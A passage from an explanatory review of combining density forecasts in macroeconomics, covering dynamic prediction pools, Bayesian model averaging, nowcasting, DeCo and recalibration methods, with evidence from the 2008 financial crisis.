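| Switching | 0.33 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | – | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Forgetting and switching have the smallest total losses, about 2.9 points each, compared with 4.2 for equal weights and 4.9 for BMA. But during the crisis, forgetting does hardly better than equal weighting. It reacts quickly, but equal weighting already has half the weight on B when the crisis begins. Most of forgetting's advantage over equal weighting comes from the calm quarters, when it can put more weight on A.

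The ranking depends on how long each period lasts. If the calm lasted much longer, keeping B's weight at one half would lose more accuracy during the calm than it gains in a short crisis. Forgetting also copes poorly with a single large shock. If B wins for only one quarter and A then resumes its usual lead, B's weight takes two years to fall back below 0.2.

### A test with two DSGE models

Del Negro and colleagues tested weights that change over time. They combined two DSGE models of the US economy, which derive the economy's behaviour from assumptions about households, firms and policy. The first, a version of the 2007 Smets and Wouters model with a time-varying inflation target, has no role for credit risk.

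The second model adds financial frictions. Banks lend to entrepreneurs, some of whom will fail to repay, and charge a spread over the deposit rate to cover the losses. The spread rises when entrepreneurs have more debt or their projects become riskier. Del Negro and colleagues estimated this model with the eight series they used for the first model, plus the gap between the yields on medium-grade (Baa) corporate bonds and ten-year Treasury bonds.

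They reconstructed the data available at the start of each quarter and re-estimated both models each time, using data from 1964 onwards. Each model then produced a density forecast of average output growth and inflation over four quarters. There are 78 forecast dates, from 1992 Q1 to 2011 Q2, each labelled by the latest quarter of GDP data then available. On 1 January 2009, for example, GDP data ended with the third quarter of 2008. Interest rates and bond yields are available without delay, so in the main test the models also used their fourth-quarter values.

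The financial-frictions model forecast better than the plain model during the dot-com bust of the early 2000s and much better during the Great Recession. The plain model was better in between and for most of the 1990s, so neither model was consistently the better choice.

### How the dynamic pool works

Del Negro and colleagues call their method a dynamic pool. It is a linear pool in which the weight $\lambda_t$ on one of the models drifts over time. A weight has to stay between 0 and 1, so they let a hidden variable $x_t$ drift freely and convert it into a weight:

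$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \Phi(x_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard normal disturbance, and $\Phi(x_t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x_t$. An $x_t$ of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, and an $x_t$ of 1.64 gives a weight of 0.95. After each outcome, the forecaster uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of values of $\lambda_t$ that would have given a better forecast, then takes the average of the resulting distribution as the weight.

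The persistence $\rho$ acts as the forgetting factor. At $\rho = 1$ the weight never changes and the dynamic pool becomes a static pool. At $\rho = 0$ only the latest outcome matters. Del Negro and colleagues estimated $\rho$ along with the weights rather than fixing it in advance, and by the end of the sample most of the probability lay between 0.75 and 0.95. This range is wide in practice, because after two years the correlation between $x_t$ and its earlier value is 0.66 if $\rho$ is 0.95 but only 0.10 if it is 0.75.

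The dynamic pool reacts less than BMA to one extreme quarter. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the average weight is 0.5. If one model then assigns almost no density to the outcome, the average weight on the other model rises only to two thirds. Under BMA, a single outcome that is 1,000 times as likely under one model as under the other would move that model's weight from 0.5 to 0.999. The dynamic pool needs several quarters of evidence to put a high weight on one model, which protects it against a one-off shock.

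The weights react more slowly than they first seem to, partly because a four-quarter forecast can't be scored until the four quarters are over. The newest forecast that could influence the weights on 1 January 2009 was a year old and covered the four quarters up to the third quarter of 2008, so the collapse in output that followed Lehman's failure had not yet affected any score. The forecasts made that January could not be fully scored until GDP data for the third quarter of 2009 were available.

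The forecaster also needs a weight for the end of the forecast period, and over four quarters the expected weight drifts back towards one half. With $\rho = 0.85$, a current weight of 0.95 implies an expected weight of only 0.74 a year later.

### Where the weights stood in the crisis

The table shows the approximate weight on the financial-frictions model, always computed with the information available at the time.

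| Date | Dynamic pool | BMA |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.7 (peak) | 1 |
| 2006 | 0.4 | slightly below 1 |
| End of 2008 | 0.5 | close to 1 |
| 2010 | 0.8 | close to 1 |

The dynamic pool's weight on the model with financial frictions started near 0.5 in 1992, drifted down during the 1990s and rose from about 1999. It fell again during the housing boom, because the model without these frictions forecast better in those years. At the end of 2008 the two models had about equal weights, and the weight on the model with financial frictions reached 0.8 only after the recession ended.

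BMA's weight on the financial-frictions model fell almost to zero in the late 1990s and stayed there for nearly four years. It jumped to nearly one in 2002, after that model had forecast better for almost two years. BMA therefore had nearly all its weight on the right model when the crisis began, but only because of the dot-com bust. After 2002, the static pool's weights moved in the same direction as the dynamic pool's, but more slowly.

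On 1 January 2009, the plain model's most likely value for average growth in output per head over the next four quarters was about 4.5 per cent, while actual growth was below −3 per cent. The financial-frictions model's forecast was only slightly too high. The dynamic pool put about half the weight on each model, so its forecast distribution had two peaks, one near the actual outcome and one in a boom. Its mean would have been a poor point forecast because it lay between the two peaks. The full distribution was much better as a density forecast because it gave the recession a substantial probability.

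*Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis* (2015), a post by the same three economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that the weights shifted early enough, because the pool stayed nearly as accurate as the better model during the Great Recession. But the pool would have stayed fairly close even if its weights had not moved. A pool with half its weight on the better model can never score more than log 2 (0.69 points) below it. At the end of 2008, the dynamic pool was practically an equal-weights pool, so the shift in weights cannot explain why it did well then.

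The weights also matter for policy. Del Negro and colleagues used the January 2009 forecasts to compare the Federal Reserve's estimated interest-rate rule with one that responds to hours worked. Both models predicted higher growth under the hours-based rule. The financial-frictions model predicted about one percentage point more inflation, while the plain model predicted that inflation might fall, with far more uncertainty. A policymaker who weighted the models equally would have had to prepare for either higher or lower inflation.

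### How much the drifting weights gained

Del Negro and colleagues report three versions of the dynamic pool. They differ in whether the data also determined how far the weights tend to spread towards 0 and 1, and in whether one model could be better on average. The table shows each version's total gain over the other methods, in log points, across all the forecasts.

| What they estimated | Gain over equal weights | Gain over BMA | Gain over the static pool |
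|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Persistence, spread and average weight | 1.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Persistence and spread | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

All the gains are positive, but those over equal weights are small. The dynamic pool's lead of 1.3 to 2.3 points over 78 forecasts means that it gave the actual outcomes a density about 2 to 3 per cent higher on average than equal weights did. The gain over BMA is 5 to 7 per cent. The table also implies that equal weights beat BMA by 2.7 points and the static pool by 3.6. Simply averaging the two densities would therefore have achieved more than half of the dynamic pool's gain over BMA.

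Much of the advantage also came from the dot-com bust. The long calm of the 1990s had moved BMA and the static pool towards the plain model, so both did badly when conditions changed around 2000. The dynamic pool also did worse than equal weights at first, but it recovered faster and was ahead by the last part of the bust. In the Great Recession, the dynamic pool's lead over the static pool was fairly modest, and BMA had an advantage because its weight was already close to one. The dynamic pool beat equal weights again only towards the end of the recession. The best evidence that drifting weights can react in time therefore comes from the dot-com bust, which was milder than the financial crisis.

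BMA's good position in 2008 also depended on a minor choice about the data. When Del Negro and colleagues left out the current quarter's interest rates and spreads, BMA's weight on the model with financial frictions was close to zero before the crisis instead of close to one, although the models' log scores were not very different. BMA adds up the differences in log scores from every past quarter, so small changes can add up to a large shift in the weights. Moving a weight from 0.99 to 0.01 requires a change of 9.2 points in the difference between the models' total scores, which is only 0.15 points a quarter over fifteen years.

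In the published version of *Dynamic prediction pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) also report an improvement over dynamic model averaging. This is a stricter test than a comparison with BMA because dynamic model averaging also gives less weight to old evidence.

### The choice of models

The test includes a model with financial frictions because economists knew by 2014 how much credit had mattered. Del Negro and colleagues point out that all the ingredients of this model were public before 2008 and that they added none of the features that later research found useful. A forecaster could therefore have built the model in time, but would not necessarily have included it. According to Liberty Street Economics, many macroeconomists before the crisis thought that spreads and other financial variables did little to improve forecasts. If neither model had contained credit spreads,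 shifting weight between them would probably have achieved little.

There were also other ways to model financial trouble. Kolasa and Rubaszek (2014), in *Forecasting with DSGE models with financial frictions*, found that financial frictions made density forecasts worse on average outside crises, which agrees with Del Negro and colleagues' results for calm periods. Frictions in the housing market were more helpful. In an earlier version of that research, which Del Negro and colleagues cite, models with housing frictions forecast the Great Recession better than models with the kind of frictions Del Negro and colleagues used. A forecaster in 2007 would have had to choose between these kinds of model or include them all.

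Using only two models also favours equal weights, because they put half the weight on the financial-frictions model from the start. If the pool had contained nine models without credit and one with it, equal weights would have given the useful model only a tenth. The pool could then have scored up to 2.3 points below that model in a single quarter, compared with 0.69 for the two-model pool. Weights based on past performance could have improved more on equal weights in such a pool, though there would also have been more weights to estimate.

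Another problem, raised by a reader of the blog post, is that the weights had moved from one model to the other so rarely that there was little basis for predicting the next move. The estimates of persistence support this objection. Until 1998, the data provided almost no information about how fast the weights should drift, and the estimate became more precise only after the models' ranking had reversed. The same reader noted that the plain model's advantage was usually small, while the financial-frictions model's advantage was large when it had one. A forecaster therefore has good reason to keep a substantial weight on the financial-frictions model even after a long run of slightly worse forecasts.

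### Three kinds of model since 1966

In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) run a much longer test, covering 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. They combine a dynamic factor model, the Smets–Wouters DSGE model and a VAR, which represent the main families of models at central banks. Each model forecasts seven US series one quarter ahead, including growth in output, consumption and investment, inflation and the federal funds rate. Every forecast uses only data from earlier quarters, but these are the figures available in February 2012 rather than real-time data.

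They first checked whether any of the models could be the true one, as BMA assumes. Of 21 tests, one for each model on each series, 19 rejected the model at the 5 per cent level, mainly because extreme outcomes occurred more often than the models implied.

The next table shows total log scores. In each column, the estimated weights start from equality at the beginning of the period.

| Forecast | 1966–2011 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 |
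|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | −1,083.9 | −540.7 | −410.9 | −100.8 |
| BMA | −1,085.0 | −541.8 | −412.0 | −101.7 |
| Static pool, re-estimated each quarter | −1,043.4 | −530.0 | −407.6 | −104.7 |
| Equal weights | −1,036.7 | −526.1 | −411.4 | −99.3 |

Equal weights beat the static pool in every period except 1985–2007, when the VAR was clearly the best model and the static pool could concentrate its weight on it. Over the whole sample, equal weights beat BMA by 48 points. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (Amisano and Geweke, 2017), the published version, accordingly recommends an equally weighted pool in its abstract.

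In 2008–2011 the static pool did worst, 5.4 points behind equal weights. It had to estimate its weights from a few very unusual quarters. Revised data are unlikely to explain this result, because they should favour methods that react quickly.

The 2008–2011 figure for BMA overstates how well it would have done, because BMA started that period with a third of the weight on each model, regardless of their performance before the crisis. A forecaster who had used BMA since 1966 would have had more than 99 per cent of the weight on the factor model from early 1972 onwards. That model scored −105.2 in 2008–2011, the worst of the three and 5.9 points below equal weights.

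The weights could not have corrected this in time. By the end of 2007, the factor model's total lead over the DSGE model was 17.7 points. The DSGE model made up 4.5 of those points over the next four years, and at that pace would have needed almost twelve more years to catch up.

Forecasters could also improve each model's density before choosing any weights. Amisano and Geweke compared densities that allow for uncertainty about each model's coefficients with densities that treat the most likely coefficients as known. Allowing for the uncertainty raised a model's log score by 75 points on average over the whole sample. Pooling these wider densities with equal weights added another 64 points over the average model. Both steps helped most in quarters with extreme outcomes.

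The models' scores differed most in the quarters that all of them predicted poorly. Amisano and Geweke found that in the twelve worst quarters, the factor model was most often the one that did much better than the other two. In the fourth quarter of 2008, however, the DSGE model did best. Even a forecaster who judged the models only by earlier bad quarters would probably have favoured the wrong one in that quarter. An equally weighted pool of the three avoided that choice and could not score more than log 3, or about 1.1 points, below the best model in any quarter.

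## Did combined distributions warn early and state their uncertainty well?

A density forecast can have a higher log score than its rivals even if its probabilities are wrong. If a forecaster gives negative growth a 10 per cent probability in each of 100 quarters, growth should be negative in about ten of them. Statisticians call forecasts with this property calibrated. In a crisis, users also need the probability of a recession to rise before official data show that output is falling.

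### Calibration and the probability integral transform

The usual check on calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. Suppose a forecast of growth is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The PIT is 0.5 if growth turns out to be 2, 0.16 if it is 1, and less than one in a million if it is −3. If the standard deviation were 3 instead, an outcome of −3 would give a PIT of 0.05.

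Over many quarters, the PITs of a calibrated forecast spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half lie between 0.25 and 0.75 and a tenth lie below 0.05 or above 0.95. The next table shows what happens when normal forecasts have the right mean but the wrong width.

| Forecast's standard deviation | True standard deviation | PITs between 0.25 and 0.75 | PITs below 0.05 or above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
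| 3 | 1 | 96% | almost none |
| 1 | 3 | 18% | 58% |

A histogram of the PITs therefore has a hump in the middle if the forecasts are too wide, a U shape if they are too narrow, and a tilt to one side if they are biased. The PITs of one-quarter-ahead forecasts should also be independent, but a forecast that adapts too slowly to a recession produces a run of low PITs.

A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. A forecaster who issues the historical distribution of growth every quarter may be well calibrated over fifty years without ever warning of a recession. Forecasts that are too wide in calm decades and too narrow in a crisis can also look calibrated over the whole sample, because the opposite errors cancel. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) simulated a pool that switched between being too narrow and too wide, and its histogram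 was almost flat, as it would be for a calibrated forecast.

### Why pooling widens a forecast

Disagreement between the members makes a linear pool wider but its mean more accurate. Let $D$ be the variance of the members' point forecasts around the average forecast. With equal weights, the pool's variance is the members' average variance plus $D$, while the MSFE of its mean is their average MSFE minus $D$. If each member's variance matches its MSFE, the pool's variance is therefore too large by $2D$.

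The earlier example of two forecasters who each know one of the two drivers of growth shows how large this effect can be. Each forecaster has an error variance of 1.16 and, if calibrated, states that figure. Their disagreement $D$ averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 1.66, while the MSFE of its mean is 0.66. Wu and Griffin cite Hora's 2004 proof that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated.

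The extra width helps when the members' distributions are too narrow, which is common because each is computed as if its model were correct. It also helps when a shift affects only some members, because their forecasts then move apart and the pool widens at once. It helps very little when all the members miss together. Suppose each member's variance is 1, $D$ is 0.25, and growth comes in 5 points below the average forecast. The pool's standard deviation is only 1.12, so the outcome is still more than four standard deviations away.

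### Densities that were too wide before the crisis

The strongest case for estimating the weights on densities comes from a period when equal weights made the forecasts too wide. Jore, Mitchell and Vahey (2010), in *Combining forecast densities from VARs with uncertain instabilities*, combined many small models of US output, prices and interest rates, using real-time data. They based each model's weight on the total log score of its past forecasts, as BMA does when all models start with equal weights. This produced accurate densities, while keeping the weights equal produced poor ones.

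The working version, by Jore, Mitchell and colleagues (2007), explains why. It used 68 vector autoregressions and single-variable models, some estimated on all the data since 1955 and others on only a rolling window of the last 40 or 60 quarters. US growth became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, at the start of the decades that economists call the Great Moderation. Models that used all the data kept the earlier volatility in their estimates, so their densities were too wide.

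Log-score weighting corrected this by giving more weight to models estimated on rolling windows. At the end of the 1985–2005 evaluation period, ordinary VARs with rolling windows had about 25 per cent of the weight for current-quarter growth, while the same VARs estimated on all the data had none. In 1970–1984, before volatility fell, the rolling windows had no such advantage for growth.

One combination Jore and colleagues tested was an equal-weights pair of models that earlier research had recommended for point forecasts. For most of the last ten years of the sample, this pair put the probability of negative growth in a quarter at 10 to 20 per cent. That implies four to eight negative quarters in ten years, but there was only one.

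These results do not show that the same weights would have worked in 2008. The evaluation ends in 2005, and the weights did well by favouring models that no longer used data from the volatile years. At the end of 2007, a 60-quarter window went back only to 1993 and contained one mild recession.

Suppose a forecaster expects annualised growth of 3 per cent. A standard deviation of 4, taken from the volatile decades, gives a 23 per cent probability of negative growth and a 1.2 per cent probability of growth below −6 per cent. A standard deviation of 2, taken from the calm decades, lowers these probabilities to 7 per cent and about one in 300,000. The wider forecast is worse in nearly every quarter of the Great Moderation but far better in late 2008. Amisano and Geweke's longer test fits this account, since their static pool beat equal weights only in 1985–2007.

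### Estimating current growth before the official figure

An estimate of growth in the current quarter, called a nowcast, can provide warning of a recession several weeks before official GDP figures appear. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes its first estimate of euro-area GDP about 45 days after the quarter ends. Euro-area output fell in the second and third quarters of 2008, but official data did not show two successive falls until 14 November.

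Mazzi, Mitchell and Montana (2014), in *Density Nowcasts and Model Combination*, tested whether combined densities could have shown the downturn sooner. They distinguished "soft" indicators, mainly business and consumer surveys, from "hard" ones such as industrial production. Surveys come out at the end of the month they describe, while industrial production figures come out about six weeks later.

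The working version, by Mazzi, Mitchell and Montana (2012), describes the design. Each model is a regression of GDP growth on a single indicator, for the euro area as a whole or for one of twelve member countries. The team produced six nowcasts for every quarter from the second quarter of 2003 to the end of 2010, using only data available at the time. Applied to the third quarter of 2008, their schedule gives these dates:

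| Date of the nowcast | Main new information | Models combined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Surveys for July and August | 214 |
| 15 September | Industrial production for July | 293 |
| 30 September | Surveys for September | 351 |
| 15 October | Industrial production for August | 430 |
| 30 October | GDP for Belgium and the US, Portuguese industrial production for September | 438 |
| 14 November | Industrial production for September | 444 |

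Mazzi and colleagues compared equal weights with weights based on past log scores. In the three nowcasts made by the end of the quarter, the log-score weight on surveys rose suddenly during the recession and came close to one at the recession's deepest point. The weight on industrial production fell, then recovered as the recession ended. By 15 days after the quarter, when two months of industrial production data were available, industrial production kept a high weight even in the recession.

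A forecaster could not have relied on the surveys' new importance in time, because a model's score improves only after the outcome is known. On 30 September 2008, the latest GDP figure was for the second quarter, so the weights could not yet reflect how well each indicator had tracked the third. A forecaster in 2007 would also have had little reason to single out Spanish surveys, which received much of the extra weight at the end of the quarter.

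Mazzi and colleagues therefore recommend equal weights until hard data for the current quarter are available. Once the second month of hard data arrives, giving more weight to hard indicators produces better-calibrated densities. In the 2012 version, they recommended the change after one month of hard data, so the best time to switch is uncertain. The evaluation covers 31 quarters and a single recession.

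Quantile regression may warn earlier than density combination. It directly estimates chosen percentiles of growth, such as the level that growth has only a 5 per cent chance of falling below. In Mazzi and Mitchell's *Nowcasting euro area GDP growth using quantile regression*, it detected the recession better than density combination did 30 and 15 days before the end of the quarter. However, it had also given negative growth a high probability during the strong growth before the crisis, so users who acted on its warnings would have had to accept false alarms.

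### More data during the quarter

Aastveit, Gerdrup and colleagues ran a similar test for the United States in *Nowcasting GDP in Real Time* (2014). The paper's 2011 version describes 516 models in three classes: 144 vector autoregressions, 360 models that each pair GDP with a leading indicator, and 12 factor models.

They first pooled the densities within each class of models, with weights based on log scores, and then pooled the three class densities in the same way. Each class therefore started with a third of the weight. If they had pooled all the models in one step, equal starting weights would have given the leading-indicator models 70 per cent of the total and the factor models 2 per cent, simply because of how many models each class contained.

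The log score of the combined density rose almost every time new data arrived during the quarter. The best class of model changed as the quarter went on, but the combination always performed well, both on log scores and in calibration tests. It also clearly beat selecting the model with the best record. Weights based on log scores adapted to new information faster than weights based on squared errors, which also improved the point nowcasts.

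Aastveit and colleagues report that using equal weights instead of log-score weights did not change their conclusions. Most of the gain came from using many models and updating them often. But the evaluation covers 82 quarters, only six of them in the Great Recession, so a good average score does not show that the densities were good in late 2008. The monthly data also came from the version available just before the first GDP release, so nowcasts made early in a quarter used some figures in their later, revised form.

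### How DeCo works

The methods so far assume that one of the members is right, or at least that some mixture of them is. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2012), in *Time-varying Combinations of Predictive Densities using Nonlinear Filtering*, drop this assumption. Their method, known as DeCo, treats the weights as hidden quantities that drift and adds a term for errors that no member can explain:

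$$y_t = w_{1,t}\,\tilde{y}_{1,t} + \dots + w_{K,t}\,\tilde{y}_{K,t} + u_t$$

Here $\tilde{y}_{k,t}$ is a random draw from the density forecast of model $k$, and $u_t$ is a normal disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. Each model also has a hidden score $x_{k,t}$, which determines its weight:

$$w_{k,t} = \frac{\exp(x_{k,t})}{\sum_{j}\exp(x_{j,t})}, \qquad x_{k,t} = x_{k,t-1} - \Delta q_{k,t} + \eta_{k,t}$$

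The first formula keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. With two models, equal scores give each a weight of 0.5, and scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The disturbance $\eta_{k,t}$ lets the scores drift. The term $\Delta q_{k,t}$ is the change in a moving average of the model's squared errors, so a model's weight tends to fall when its errors grow. Billio and colleagues call this term "learning" and also test a version without it.

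No formula gives the exact distribution of the hidden weights, so DeCo approximates it with a particle filter. The computer keeps a large number of guesses about the weights, called particles, and repeats four steps each quarter:

1. Move each particle by a random amount, because the weights may have drifted.
2. Work out the forecast that each particle implies.
3. When the outcome arrives, give each particle a probability in proportion to the density it gave that outcome.
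4. Draw a new set of particles, so that probable ones multiply and improbable ones disappear.

Suppose there are only three particles. Model A predicts growth of 2 and model B predicts −2. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, and growth turns out to be −1.

| Particle's weight on A | Implied forecast | Density of the outcome | New probability of the particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.39 | 58.5% |
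| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 36.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 5.3% |

The average weight on A falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The spread of the particles also measures how uncertain the weights are. Billio and colleagues used 1,000 particles and ran the filter separately for each of 1,000 sets of draws from the models' forecasts.

DeCo averages draws from the forecasts, so its result differs from a linear pool. For two forecasts with means of 1 and 3 and variances of 1, an equal-weights pool has a variance of 2, while DeCo with fixed weights of one half and independent draws has a variance of 0.5 plus $\sigma^2$. Most of DeCo's allowance for error therefore comes from $\sigma^2$ and from uncertainty about the weights. If growth falls far below every model's forecast, the gap goes into $u_t$, and a large gap is a sign that all the models are missing something.

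Billio and colleagues checked the method on simulated data. In one test, the data-generating process changed after 50 of 100 periods, and the weight on the new model rose to nearly one, where the weight on the old model had been. Both models were already in the set, so the test resembles a return to a familiar regime more than a new kind of crisis. In another test, they removed the true model from the set, and the disturbance $u_t$ grew, as intended.

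### What DeCo found for US growth

The main test combined six models to forecast US GDP growth and inflation one quarter ahead from 1970 to 2009. Two had fixed coefficients, two switched between regimes, and two had drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. The table shows the results for GDP growth.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model of past growth | 0.881 | −1.320 |
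| Best single model | 0.850 | −1.185 |
| BMA | 0.852 | −1.211 |
| Static pool | 0.844 | −1.151 |
| DeCo without learning | 0.649 | −1.129 |
| DeCo with learning | 0.648 | −1.097 |

DeCo's root mean squared error was 24 per cent lower than BMA's for GDP and 29 per cent lower for inflation. Equal weights did worse than the best single model. Billio and colleagues chose the learning settings that gave the lowest error on the same GDP data, which favours the version with learning. But the version without learning had almost the same error, so the choice of settings does not explain DeCo's lead.

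The size of that lead is surprising. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the equal-weights average of the same models was no better than the best of them. DeCo must therefore have shifted weight to the right models quarter after quarter, even though Billio and colleagues describe the uncertainty about the weights as enormous. The gain in density forecasts was more ordinary. DeCo with learning gave the outcomes a density about 6 per cent higher on average than the static pool did.

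The advantage over the simple model built up throughout the sample and did not depend on the crisis. The crisis did change the disturbance, the part of growth that the models left unexplained. Its 95 per cent range excluded zero in the 1970s, the early 1980s and the financial crisis, which means that the whole set of models was off target in those periods. The disturbance was much smaller during the Great Moderation. A forecaster who tracked it would have had a useful sign of trouble, but only after the first large errors.

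Billio and colleagues also computed recession probabilities, which rose above 0.5 in every US recession in the sample. The probabilities rose late at the start of recessions, partly because the definition used requires a quarter in which growth was higher than in each of the two quarters before it and the two after it. The forecaster already knows the first four of these five growth rates and predicts only the last. The probability therefore stays at zero until growth has slowed, so it is better at confirming a recession than at warning of one.

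Aastveit, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2014), in *Combined Density Nowcasting in an uncertain economic environment*, later applied hidden, drifting weights of this kind to factor-model nowcasts, where new data arrive during the quarter.

### Share prices in the crisis

Billio and colleagues' second application shows more clearly how combining forecasts can help when they are overconfident. They combined two forecast distributions for six-month returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1991 to mid-2010. They built one from individual forecasters' answers to the Livingston survey. The other was a normal distribution with the historical mean and volatility of returns.

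| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 11.23 | −20.44 |
| Historical distribution | 12.62 | −3.98 |
| DeCo | 11.54 | −3.88 |

The survey gave the best point forecasts but very poor density forecasts. Its distribution reflected only the disagreement among forecasters, who tended to agree just before prices fell sharply. Over 39 half-years, it scored about 640 log points below the historical distribution. DeCo kept most of the survey's point accuracy and avoided the extreme scores.

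The historical distribution may have been too wide, since none of the 39 returns fell outside its 95 per cent range. This is weak evidence, because even a perfect 95 per cent range would have a 14 per cent chance of containing all 39.

DeCo responded to the crisis after prices had fallen. In June 2008, it gave the survey most of the weight in the lower tail of the distribution. In December, after Lehman Brothers had failed, it moved weight in that tail to the historical distribution.

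An investor with moderate risk aversion could still have benefited from following DeCo. That portfolio earned 7.0 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 10.9, while one that followed the survey alone earned 7.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 15.6. DeCo's economic gains were largest in turbulent periods, including 2008.

*Optimal Portfolio Choice under Decision-Based Model Combinations* (Pettenuzzo and Ravazzolo, 2015) weights each model by its past value to an investor rather than by its squared errors. It measures that value by the certainty equivalent return, the risk-free return that the investor would consider as good as the risky portfolio. With ordinary linear models, this combination raised the certainty equivalent return by almost one percentage point a year compared with any rival combination. The larger gain came from allowing the models' coefficients and volatility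 to drift, which added more than 1.5 points, for a total of 2.46 per cent.

Casarin, Grassi and colleagues (2019), in *Forecast Density Combinations with Dynamic Learning for Large Data Sets*, extended DeCo to thousands of members and tested it on the crisis. They used 1,856 US shares and several models in which volatility changes over time to produce more than 7,000 density forecasts. From these they built a density for the return on the S&P 500 in 2007–2009.

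Estimating thousands of drifting weights would be impractical, so Casarin and colleagues sorted the forecasts into four clusters by features such as volatility and the thickness of the tails. Only the four cluster weights drift freely. Within a cluster, each forecast gets either an equal weight or one based on its past log score. A forecast can move to another cluster as its features change, and a stock can leave the set, as Lehman Brothers did after its default.

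The combination forecast average returns, volatility and extreme losses substantially better than either models of the index alone or a benchmark that assumes returns are unpredictable. The improvement included Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability, such as 1 per cent. This is the best evidence in these studies that a combination can describe the risk of extreme outcomes well during a crisis.

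This result does not transfer easily to GDP. Unlike GDP, share prices are available without delay and never revised, and firms differ in how badly a crisis affects them, so the members' densities contain varied and current information about risk. Casarin and colleagues also report gains for US output, inflation, interest rates and employment, using 142 quarterly series, but over about 25 years rather than the crisis alone.

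### Correcting a distribution after combining it

If a combined forecast is persistently too wide, too narrow or biased, the forecaster can correct it without changing the weights. If $F_t(y)$ is the probability that the pool gives to outcomes up to $y$, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{F}_t(y) = \tau\left(F_t(y)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is an increasing function from 0 to 1 that the forecaster estimates from past PITs. Suppose 80 per cent of past outcomes fell in the middle half of the pool, which means that the pool was too wide. The correction multiplies the density by 1.6 in the middle half and by 0.4 in the tails. The log score then rises by 0.47 when the outcome falls in the middle and drops by 0.92 when it does not. If outcomes keep falling in the middle 80 per cent of the time, the average gain is 0.19.

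This correction is dangerous when conditions change. If a crisis makes the same pool too narrow, so that only 18 per cent of outcomes fall in the middle half of its distribution, the correction lowers the log score by 0.67 per quarter on average. A forecaster who had used PITs from the Great Moderation to correct an overly wide pool would have entered 2008 with less probability in the tails.

Wu and Griffin therefore let the correction change over time. They compare three approaches. The first is a static correction that weights all past PITs equally. The second is a score-driven correction, which moves after each outcome in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. It averages over five speeds of adjustment, including none, with weights that discount old evidence. The third adds a small neural network that can adjust the correction before the outcome is known, based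 on the shape of the current forecast, such as its width and tail length.

The next table shows the average gain in log score per period over the static correction in some of their simulations. All three rows use a simple two-parameter correction.

| Error in the original pool | Score-driven correction | With the neural network added |
|---|---|---|
| Always too narrow | −0.021 | −0.016 |
| Usually too wide | −0.016 | +0.059 |
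| Switches between too narrow and too wide | +0.091 | +0.118 |

Adaptive corrections do much better when the error switches, but only add noise when it is constant. The network also responded faster than the other two approaches. When the members' forecasts moved apart and the pool became too wide, the network improved the log score by about 0.2 in the first period, while the others showed almost no gain for at least 30 periods.

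That speed depends on a change in the shape of the pooled distribution. In the simulation, disagreement among the members widened the distribution, and the network could respond. In 2008, most forecasters of output missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A pool of such forecasts can become much too narrow without changing shape, which leaves the network with no change to respond to.

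On real data the gains were modest. For US inflation from 1961 to 2014, the original pool tended to predict too much inflation and failed most tests for evenly spread PITs. All the corrections fixed this. The static correction gave the largest gain in log score, 0.032 per quarter, but the gain was not statistically significant. The PITs were still correlated over time, so similar errors still occurred in runs. The 95 per cent intervals benefited most clearly, with a score-driven correction improving a measure of their width and coverage by about 9 per cent.

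Over a shorter evaluation window of 100 quarters, the static corrections lowered the pool's log score by 0.07 to 0.13 per quarter, while the best score-driven correction raised it by 0.015. The pool was already close to calibrated in that period, so estimating corrections mostly added noise.

The same was true of monthly exchange rates against the dollar from 1990 to 2020. For most of the nine currencies, the pool was nearly calibrated without correction, and no method improved its log score significantly. The pool's weights depended on recent performance, and its 90 per cent interval for the pound widened sharply in 2008–09 and then narrowed again. Wu and Griffin applied the same corrections to Bayesian predictive synthesis, which treats the members' forecasts as inputs to a regression with drifting coefficients. The synthesis's interval for the pound hardly changed in 2008–09. Its distributions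 for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen were too wide, and score-driven corrections raised its log score for these currencies by up to 0.05 per month.

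## Did models with drifting parameters forecast the crisis better?

In a time-varying-parameter model, the coefficients can change a little each period, whereas reweighting a set of forecasts leaves the underlying models unchanged. With such a model, the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether or when a structural break has happened. The risk is that a single shock shifts the coefficients as if it were a lasting change.

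### How a drifting model learns

With a single predictor $x_t$, whose value the forecaster knows in advance, the model is

$$y_t = \beta_t x_t + e_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + v_t$$

The disturbance $e_t$ has variance $H$. The coefficient follows a random walk, so it equals last quarter's coefficient plus a small random change $v_t$. Nobody observes $\beta_t$ directly. The forecaster estimates it with the Kalman filter, which corrects the estimate after each outcome in proportion to the latest forecast error:

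$$\hat\beta_t = \hat\beta_{t-1} + k_t\,(y_t - \hat\beta_{t-1}x_t), \qquad k_t = \frac{P_t x_t}{P_t x_t^2 + H}$$

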